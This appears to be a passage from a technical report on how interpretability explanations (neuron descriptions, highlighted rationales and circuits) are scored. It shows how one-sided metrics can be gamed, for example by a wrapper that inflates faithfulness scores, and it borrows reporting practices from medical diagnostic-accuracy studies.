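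Testing on artificial inputs avoids the shortage of examples but can introduce the opposite bias. Some researchers use a generative model to produce pictures that fit a description, then compare the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary pictures. If the description is "black cat", a neuron for all cats will respond to every generated picture. The ordinary pictures may include unlabelled black cats, so these studies tend to use metrics that tolerate missing labels and therefore favour narrow descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision on generated inputs with recall on real ones, as Huang and colleagues did.

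### Detection scoring

Current methods for testing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features mostly ask a language model to classify texts rather than predict exact activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) introduced a version called detection. One model reads 40 short texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A second model uses the description to decide which texts in a new, mixed set activate the feature. The main tests used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating texts.

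The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 51% for randomly assigned descriptions and 54% for a sparse autoencoder with random weights. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features.

A related score, fuzzing, tests whether words marked in each text fit the description. Descriptions that are too vague about context can still score well. One feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs also occur in many texts that don't activate the feature.

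Detection tests a description on both activating and non-activating texts, so a description that fits everything scores only 50%. But with equal numbers of each, detection accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy and has the same problem with rare concepts. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and its description fits all of those texts and an equal number of others. A random sample of 100 non-activating texts has a 90% chance of containing none of those others, and the description then gets a perfect score.

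The balanced mixture also hides how often the description would be wrong in ordinary text. If the second model correctly identifies 80% of the activating texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, its detection accuracy on the balanced mixture is 87.5%. But if only one text in a thousand activates the feature, just 1.6% of the texts the model accepts would be activating ones.

The baseline changes with the mix of examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each description on four activating sequences and ten random ones. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a model that always answers no is right on 10 out of 14, or 71%. A score of 71% on this test may therefore be weaker evidence for a description than 60% on a balanced set, where the same model would score 50%.

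Detection tests still commonly use random non-activating texts. *DECODE* (2026) uses them, as do van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which tests how much detection scores depend on arbitrary choices. They rescored the same features under different conditions and measured what share of the variation came from stable differences between features. They regard a share below 0.5 as poor.

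Detection was the most stable of the four scores overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every condition. When a different model wrote the descriptions, detection's stability was 0.75 for one language model's features and 0.85 for another's. When only the random set of examples changed, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. A single detection score is therefore weak evidence that one feature has a better description than another, even if the non-activating texts were hard enough.

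### Choosing similar non-activating texts

A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would score nearly perfectly on detection because random texts rarely contain the word. If every non-activating text contained "stop" in some other context, the description's accuracy would drop to 50%.

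Researchers have found such texts in two ways. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) picks non-activating passages whose overall meaning is similar to that of activating ones. Paulo and colleagues proposed using texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tried the second approach on eight language models. They scored descriptions of 100 random features per model, comparing up to 50 activating texts per feature first with random non-activating texts and then with similar ones. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

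| Model | Random non-activating texts | Similar non-activating texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, which removes about two fifths of the advantage over chance. When the describing and judging models swapped roles, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Much of these descriptions' score against random texts therefore comes from recognizing the general topic.

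The differences between models also shrink. Gemma-2-9B leads GPT-2 by 0.08 with random texts, but the two are level with similar texts. Their descriptions may still differ in quality, because the similar features may be closer to the target in one model than in the other, which would make that model's test harder.

Similar texts are also chosen to be difficult, so error rates on them overstate how often a description would fail on ordinary text. But these texts help find descriptions that are slightly too broad, which random texts rarely reveal.

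### Describing only the strong activations

A researcher may reply that a description of a neuron's strongest activations is useful as long as nobody claims more for it. In its announcement, OpenAI was careful to say that, according to GPT-4, the high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, so their recall of 0.50 includes weak responses that OpenAI's claim didn't cover. That claim could also be true of a description with low precision, since a neuron's strongest responses could all be to days of the week even if it didn't respond to "Thursday".

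Experiments by Paulo and colleagues give this reply some support. For one feature, a description written from the strongest activations mentioned food and leftovers and had a detection accuracy of 89%. A description written from the whole range of activations referred vaguely to prepositions and possession and had an accuracy of 54%. For another feature, the description from the whole range was more accurate, at 93% compared with 74%. That feature's strongest activations suggested the concept of a buffer, but it also responded to "buff" and "Buffy".

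On average, descriptions based on the strongest activations did worse. They were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the weaker activations, which aren't just noise. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) had people pick out the text that didn't belong with a feature's activating examples. Their accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but well above chance even for the weakest.

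Limiting the claim to strong activations still doesn't remove the need for negative cases. "Animal" fits every picture that strongly activates the pets neuron, and so does "picture". To show that "pet" is the better description, a researcher has to check animals that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues point to earlier work in which neurons in BERT seemed to have one clear meaning based on their strongest activations in one dataset, but a completely different meaning in another.

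A description with these limits can still suggest what to investigate next, as Huang and colleagues accept, but it is a poor basis for editing a model or for monitoring. When they replaced neurons' values with those from other inputs, they found little or no evidence that the model's answers changed as the descriptions implied. Someone who uses the "days of the week" neuron to find mentions of weekdays needs to know how many it misses and how many of its activations are false alarms, and they can't work out either figure from its strongest activations.

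## Highlighted words in text classifiers, and scores that are themselves tested

Before researchers scored circuits, they were explaining text classifiers by highlighting words in the input. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, a rationale is the set of words that supposedly justifies the label. People can mark rationales by hand, or a method such as LIME can choose them. LIME runs the classifier on many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. As with circuits, researchers often test a rationale by checking whether it alone still produces the original output.

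### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into a benchmark. It collected seven datasets with human rationales and proposed two scores for whether a rationale reflects what the model relied on. Below, m is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text x, and r is the rationale.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

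Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a necessity test for circuits.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "Hardly a dull moment, and superb acting" is positive. The table uses invented figures to compare two one-word rationales.

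| Rationale | Confidence on the rationale alone | Confidence on the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "hardly" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

"Superb" has the better sufficiency because it sounds positive by itself. "Hardly" has the better comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "a dull moment".

Both scores are one-sided because they track only the class the model predicted. A sufficiency of 0.02 doesn't show how the model would treat "superb" in a negative review, such as one that praises the trailer and pans the film.

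A good sufficiency score can also mean that the model's confidence barely depends on the text. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the classifier was poor, and randomly chosen words had a sufficiency of 0.005, better than words chosen by attention (0.022) or gradients (0.031). On film reviews, where the classifier was accurate, random words scored 0.330, worse than the three real methods, which scored between 0.093 and 0.112. DeYoung and colleagues included this random baseline from the start and described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

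### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily a developer could inflate both scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. The method relies on a rationale, or a text with its rationale removed, looking different from an ordinary document. It puts a wrapper around the classifier that works as follows.

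1. A second model detects whether the input is a full text, a rationale for some label, or a text with such a rationale removed.
2. For a full text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's answer.
3. For a rationale, it gives the matching label a probability of 1.
4. For a text without its rationale, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In the example above, the wrapped classifier is still 90% confident about the full review, and the highlighted word is still "superb". But the classifier is now 100% confident when given "superb" alone and 0% confident when given the rest of the review, so sufficiency improves from 0.02 to −0.10 and comprehensiveness from 0.10 to 0.90. These are the best possible values for a model that is 90% confident about the full review.

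The next table shows the results on real data, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps the original convention. IG stands for the integrated gradients method.

| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews | IG | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
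| Film reviews | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| BoolQ | IG | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

The classifier's F1 score on full texts didn't change on either dataset. On two others it fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a full text as a fragment. Sufficiency barely changed on film reviews because it was already near its limit.

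Hsia and colleagues also applied the wrapper to a method that highlights random words. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, this raised its comprehensiveness score from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best unwrapped method scored 0.31. They report identical results for the random method on film reviews and BoolQ, so one set is probably a copying error.

They conclude that the two scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. In their view, optimising a benchmark within its rules isn't cheating, because benchmarks exist to encourage it. Optimising should therefore bring real progress, as lowering the error rate on ImageNet did for computer vision. With these two scores, it can produce high scores without changing the explanations.

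The scores correctly describe how the wrapped classifier responds to fragments, but users want to know why the model labels whole documents as it does. The experiment matters most for comparisons between different models. It casts less doubt on comparisons between two highlighting methods on one fixed model, since nobody has trained that model to respond to fragments.

### Use and defence of the scores since 2023

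Researchers still use both scores. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, calls them "widely adopted", and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes sufficiency as a key metric. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study how removing attention layers from language models affects how faithful explanations are. Removing layers may also change how a model handles fragments, so a change in score is hard to attribute to the explanations alone.

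*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes instead of measuring confidence. The wrapper would still manipulate this metric because it keeps the predicted label on every rationale it detects and switches to another label when the rationale is missing.

The most developed defence comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as they do for "superb" and "hardly". They argue that the scores can both be right because they test different things. Sufficiency tests whether the words in a rationale are enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. Which of these matters depends on the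 use. US lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official guidance forbids leaving any of them out.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the scores disagree, but it doesn't address Hsia and colleagues' argument, because a developer could choose the right score for the purpose and still inflate it with a wrapper.

### Selectors that encode the answer

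In some classifiers, a selector reads the whole text and passes a few words, the rationale, to a predictor that assigns the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues considered such systems inherently faithful because the predictor can't use words it never receives, so they didn't compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them.

The weakness is that the selector's choice of words can itself carry information. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that passes on a full stop when the review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor can learn this code and label every review correctly, even though the punctuation is not evidence of what the reviewer thought.

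Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such codes in systems that train the selector and predictor together. One of these systems, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per picture. With ten digits and 784 pixels, the selector can reserve a pixel for each digit. Jethani and colleagues also proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the training objective favours selecting at most one feature.

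Adding negative cases to make the test two-sided would expose a circuit that always answers yes, but not such a selector, because the punctuation code gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%.

The two problems are more alike when researchers run each picture only through the circuit for its own class, as Anani and colleagues did. The choice of circuit then reveals the label, just as the selector's choice between a comma and a full stop does, although the selector works out the label from the text and the researcher already has it.

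To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a test that replaces the predictor with an independent evaluator trained on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. A random choice of features carries no code, so the evaluator can learn only what the visible features themselves indicate. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For INVASE, another joint method, replacing the predictor lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 50.3%. For their own method, REAL-X, which trains the predictor separately from the selector, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

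The replacement values matter too, as they do in ablation. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether a shop will sell ice cream, which it does only on days of at least 25 °C. If the system replaces hidden features with 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. Temperature then seems unimportant on those days, although it determines every sale. Ellinson and colleagues instead draw replacement values at random from the data, which makes a hidden value much harder to recognise. They found no such leakage in their experiments.

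### Codes made of plausible words

EVAL-X detects codes made of meaningless features, but a code can also consist of words that sound like evidence. Hsia and colleagues took only each film review's label from the classifier and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5%.

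Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition of the problem. A selector encodes if knowing that it chose certain words changes the probability of the label, even for someone who has already seen those words:

P(label | words, selector chose them) ≠ P(label | words)

One of their experiments uses reviews that contain one adjective about the writer's day and then one about the film. Each review ends either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Suppose good and bad adjectives are equally common, as are the two endings. Someone who sees only that the second adjective is "wonderful" should be 75% sure that the film review is positive, because the label is certainly positive if the adjectives stay in place and equally likely to be positive or negative if they are swapped. But if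 a selector uses the ending to pick the adjective that applies to the film, and shows only that adjective, the visible word matches the label every time.

The adjective example also explains an apparent conflict between two results. Puli and colleagues proved that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, yet Hsia and colleagues matched the classifier's accuracy with a code. The proof concerns the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the correct label, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and the area under the ROC curve. In the example, the evaluator has perfect accuracy but assigns the correct label a probability of only 75%. Its log score is therefore −0.29, while the full text would allow a score of 0.

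The log score can still rank an encoding selector too high. A selector that always shows the second adjective doesn't encode, but it scores only −0.56. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X log score − α × (information about the label in the choice of words)

Puli and colleagues set α to 20. In the adjective example, the choice of words carries 0.216 units of information, so the encoding selector's score falls to −4.60, well below the −0.69 of random guessing. The other selector's score stays at −0.56. Estimating the penalty requires trained models, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make good explanations look bad.

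They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to label such reviews and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending. Its explanations scored −2.78.

### Diagnosticity

The wrapper and the encoding selectors are individual counterexamples. Diagnosticity instead measures how often a metric gets the right result, by treating the metric as a test and giving it pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. In the notation of Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, who take the idea from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, the diagnosticity of a metric F is

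D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Choosing at random gives 0.5. This resembles the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

It is hard to find pairs of explanations where we know which one is faithful. Chan and colleagues used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanations, but random text isn't a believable written explanation. Zaman and Srivastava solve this by editing a language model so that one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

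They tested seven metrics on four tasks. These metrics apply to written explanations, so the results don't directly test ERASER's scores, although several of the metrics also work by removing or altering the explanation. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works on both explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it.

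| Metric | What it checks | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Do the same input words drive the answer and the explanation? | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | Does the explanation help another model predict the answer? | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | If an inserted word changes the answer, does the explanation mention it? | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
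| Early Answering | Does cutting the reasoning short change the answer? | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | Does replacing the reasoning with dots change the answer? | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | Does a mistake in the reasoning change the answer? | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | Does the answer survive a rewording? | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
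| CC-SHAP, before the answer | Do the same input words drive the answer and the reasoning? | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No metric was significantly better than chance in every case. Paraphrasing was the most consistent. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, significantly so in five, but its highest score was 0.61. Filler Tokens scored 0.82 on one model's facts and 0.28 on the other's, so a metric that does well on one model may do badly on another.

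The metrics that score near 0 may be uninformative rather than systematically wrong, because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. Metrics with only a few possible values often give both explanations the same score, and a metric that always did so would get 0, not 0.5. If ties counted as half, Simulatability's 0.013 on Qwen's facts could be as high as 0.51. When Zaman and Srivastava scored Filler Tokens by whether the answer changed, instead of by how much its probability changed, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

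The known answers are also only as reliable as the edits. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more probable than the other one under each edited model. It nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's 0.94 and 0.32 on analogies are hard to interpret. Even a perfect metric would score only 0.8 if 80% of the pairs were labelled correctly. The task with several reasoning steps has only 200 questions, so a metric must score about 0.57 to be significantly better than chance.

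### Diagnosticity for circuit metrics

Researchers could test circuit metrics in the same way on small networks with built-in circuits. Geng and colleagues came close to such a test when they measured misranking rates.

Edited models suggest a stricter design, in which two networks give the same answers through different components. The toy model has a detector d and an inhibitor that rejects lookalikes. In version 1, component i does the inhibiting and component j does nothing. In version 2, they swap roles. The right circuit for version 1 is therefore {d, i}, and {d, j} is the wrong one.

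With replacement values from a plain background, both circuits match version 1 on every picture of the object. They therefore get the same faithfulness score on those pictures, and the score's diagnosticity is 0, or 0.5 if ties count as half. If the test also includes lookalikes, the score ranks the circuits correctly, because {d, i} rejects the lookalikes, as the model does, and {d, j} accepts them.

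The result would depend on how researchers choose the wrong circuits. If they swap components at random, many wrong circuits will lack the detector and fail even on pictures of the object. A one-sided score would rank most of those pairs correctly and look highly diagnostic. The pairs therefore need to include circuits that go wrong only on negative cases.

Large language models are harder to use for this. Zaman and Srivastava's main editing method puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it creates no new circuit. They also tried MEMIT, which changes the weights. But knowing which weights changed doesn't reveal every component the model uses to answer the question, and a circuit benchmark needs that full list.

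## What the cases share and what an evaluation should report

Circuits, neuron descriptions and highlighted words are different kinds of explanation, but researchers test them all by sorting items into groups and comparing the result with a standard. In each case, a useless or incomplete explanation can get a top score.

| Case | Items to classify | Reference standard | Side scored | Degenerate winner |
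|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-class circuits | Photographs | The label | Pictures of the circuit's own class | A circuit that always names its class |
| Indirect object identification | Prompts | The model's answer | In effect, the prompts the model gets right | An ideal solver of the task |
| Recovery of a known circuit | Edges | A hand-found or built-in circuit | The known edges, if a study reports only the share recovered | A circuit that keeps every edge |
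| Circuits for one task among several | Prompts from all the tasks | The model's answer | The circuit's own task | A backbone of components that all the tasks share |
| Neuron descriptions | Words or pictures | The neuron's activation | The inputs that activate it most | An over-broad description, such as "picture" |
| Highlighted words | Texts | The label | Both classes, but only after a selector has chosen the words | A selector that encodes the answer |

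As one of the checks on edge recovery, Khadka measures the share of the published components that a new circuit contains. The whole network would score 100% on this check, but Khadka also reports the number of edges, which would show that nothing had been left out.

Scoring the missing side exposes every winner in the last column except the selector, whose code takes an independent evaluator to detect.

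### Where the comparison with medical tests breaks down

The comparison with medical tests works well for counting errors, but a blood test can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. A circuit is supposed to show how the network works, so correct answers are only part of the evidence for it.

A circuit's output also depends on the values that replace the ablated components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore defines every score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed a random half of the 512 units in one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier. The test then swapped some of the remaining units' values between two pictures, in both the reduced network and the original, and compared the networks' outputs. The outputs matched 95.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but only 52.1%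 of the time when the chance was 50%.

Unlike doctors, interpretability researchers can create a matching negative case, for example by editing the crocodile out of a photograph.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

*STARD 2015* lists 30 items that every study of diagnostic accuracy should report. They include the test's intended use, the reason for choosing the reference standard, and whether the researchers set the threshold for a positive result in advance. A study should also report which other illnesses the people without the target disease had, the full table of test results against the reference standard, and confidence intervals.

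*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI with 18 new or modified items. Under its checklist, researchers should report the sample sizes for training, validation and testing, and whether the data match the distribution of the condition among the intended users.

A checklist may not change practice much. After the original STARD list appeared in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more items on average.

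### Easy negatives and separate control groups

A study of a pneumonia test might compare hospital patients who have pneumonia with healthy students. The test will rarely be positive for the students, but it may often be positive for people who cough for other reasons, and doctors will use it on them. This is an example of spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that controls who are the "healthiest of the healthy" inflate specificity, while very sick patients inflate sensitivity.

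Spectrum bias is a particular risk in case-control studies, which recruit patients and controls separately. The same review cites an analysis of 184 studies in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, a threefold overestimate would make a specificity of 90% look like 96%.

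The size of the bias varies. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for studies that included healthy controls and 0.85 for studies whose controls all had a similar inflammatory illness, but it doesn't test whether the difference is significant. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control groups didn't materially change the results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation*, a review of eye scans, the control groups were too narrow for a pooled estimate of one scan's specificity.

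Most two-sided tests of circuits are also case-control studies, because researchers collect the crocodile pictures and the other pictures separately. Using teapots as the other pictures is like using healthy students as the controls, while using alligators is like using people with a cough. Neuron-description scores fell for the same reason when similar texts replaced random ones.

Researchers should therefore report specificity separately for each kind of negative. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. Sensitivity or specificity varied with age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result, but not all of these factors changed the likelihood ratios. Elie and Coste call this variation a spectrum bias only when the likelihood ratios change too, because the meaning of a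 positive result then differs between groups.

A case-control study also can't estimate predictive value directly, because the researcher decides how many positive and negative cases to include. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), accept this design for the first evaluation of a test. They also used it to study hearing screening at school entry, because so few children have the condition being screened for. The design suits an image class that makes up one picture in a thousand for the same reason. The researcher can then calculate predictive value from the measured rates and a stated base rate.

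### Imperfect reference standards

If a reference standard contains errors that are independent of the test's errors, the test usually looks worse than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, where the reference standard mislabels 10% of each group. The standard therefore labels 180 cases positive, of which 90 are positive and 90 are negative. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% labels 72 of those positives and 18 of those negatives as positive, so its sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 180, or 50%.

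Shared mistakes can have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* considers a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a reference standard that detects only half of the patients. The measured sensitivity is still 80% if the two make independent mistakes, but it rises to 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

A circuit is part of the model, so the two are likely to share mistakes. If a researcher uses the model's answers in place of the true labels, the circuit may look like a better crocodile detector than it is. The correction methods in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* wouldn't solve this, because they assume the mistakes are independent.

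The problem disappears if the claim is about the model, not crocodiles. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) makes a similar point about dental X-rays. An expert's reading of an X-ray is an adequate standard for software that claims to find dark areas on it, but not for software that claims to detect the disease.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends calling the rates positive and negative percent agreement, instead of sensitivity and specificity, when the comparison isn't with a true reference standard. It also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Circuit researchers could likewise write "agreement with the model" when the reference answers come from the model.

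### A protocol for circuits

The following protocol combines published proposals for interpretability with requirements adapted here from medicine.

1. State what the circuit should explain, and choose the reference standard to match.
2. Before the test, fix the circuit, the ablation and the threshold for a yes. Use inputs that played no part in the search.
3. Include near negatives (such as alligators), far negatives (such as teapots) and object-removed negatives (the same riverbank without the crocodile).
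4. Publish all four counts for the circuit, the full model, a circuit that always answers yes, and random circuits of equal size. Count each kind of negative separately.
5. Give a confidence interval for each rate.
6. State the positive predictive value at a named base rate.

Several of these steps have precedents in interpretability. *Criterion M4*, from the Mechanistic Validity project, lists failure to measure the false-positive rate as a common fault, but it concerns methods that classify a model's components, so applying it to pictures or prompts is an adaptation. In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to state the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, to give intervals, and to correct for multiple comparisons or say that they haven't. Shi and colleagues and Khadka already compare circuits with random ones. The three kinds of negatives, the constant-answer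 row and the stated base rate are this report's adaptations, although others have already proposed matched negatives for circuits.

Step 2 also covers what stays active outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the stricter test as their main measure, in which only the selected edges are active. They also report the more permissive version for comparison.

Pictures with an object removed may carry editing traces that distinguish them from the originals. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found that file headers alone could separate the real faces from the computer-generated ones in one of their test sets. One precaution is to edit the positive pictures too, for example by removing a bush instead of the crocodile. Singh and colleagues also found that their detector, when all its inputs were missing, gave a 99.95% probability that a picture was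 AI-generated. Running a circuit with every component ablated would reveal any similar default answer.

The next table illustrates the protocol with invented results for a crocodile circuit, using the true label as the reference standard. Each cell gives the number of yes answers, then the number of no answers.

| | Crocodile (500) | Alligator (500) | Crocodile removed (500) | Other pictures (5,000) |
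|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 475 / 25 | 200 / 300 | 50 / 450 | 10 / 4,990 |
| Full model | 390 / 110 | 40 / 460 | 10 / 490 | 1 / 4,999 |
| Always answers yes | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Random circuits, average of 100 | 3 / 497 | 3 / 497 | 3 / 497 | 30 / 4,970 |

On crocodile pictures alone, the circuit looks better than the model, with a sensitivity of 95% compared with 78%. Its specificity over all 6,000 negatives also looks good, at 95.7%, but most of those negatives are easy. On alligators, its specificity is only 60%, compared with the model's 92%. The circuit also outputs yes for 10% of the pictures with the crocodile removed, compared with 2% for the model, so it relies more on the background.

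Suppose someone searches a million photographs. 1,000 show crocodiles, 1,000 show alligators and the rest show other things. At the rates in the table, the circuit would find 950 crocodiles but also accept 400 alligators and about 2,000 other pictures, for a predictive value of 28%. The full model would find 780 crocodiles and accept 80 alligators and about 200 other pictures, for a predictive value of 74%.

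### How many negatives are enough

A test can find no false positives even when the true false-positive rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 negatives, this probability is 5% when p is 5.8%, so finding no false positives is compatible with a rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

If a test on n negatives produces no false positives, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is approximately 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 negatives, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A full model with a thousand classes may have an average false-positive rate of only 0.02% per class, and showing that a circuit does as well takes about 15,000 negatives. Anani and colleagues had 4,950 pictures of other classes available, so even a perfect result would only have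 shown a rate below about 0.06%.

The model's predictive value in the example is uncertain for the same reason. It rests on one false positive among 5,000 other pictures, and the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.0005% to 0.11%. From this uncertainty alone, the predictive value could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

The negatives also need to be independent, so ten edited copies of one photograph don't count as ten negatives. A larger sample does nothing to reduce bias, as the FDA guidance points out. For example, adding 10,000 more pictures of teapots wouldn't show how the circuit responds to alligators.

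These calculations assume that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. If the researcher instead keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, a different kind of interval is needed, such as Asiaee's, which remains valid however often the researcher checks. In one experiment on indirect object identification, the method copied the original values of selected heads into a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the model's margin this restored. It certified a recovery of at least 90% for a 13-head circuit after 102 samples, while a more conservative method needed 1,875. But a circuit with only three heads was certified at the same level after 110 samples.

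A one-sided score is still one-sided when its interval is narrow. In Asiaee's experiment with handwritten digits, an unreduced copy of the network agreed with the original every time and was certified at 90% after 64 tests. A circuit that always answers "crocodile" would be certified just as quickly on crocodile pictures. Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate but doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing.

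To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends running both on the same inputs and reporting an interval for the difference in faithfulness. A clear difference still doesn't prove that the higher-scoring circuit is better, since Geng and colleagues found misranked pairs in all fourteen tasks even with resample ablation.

### Objections

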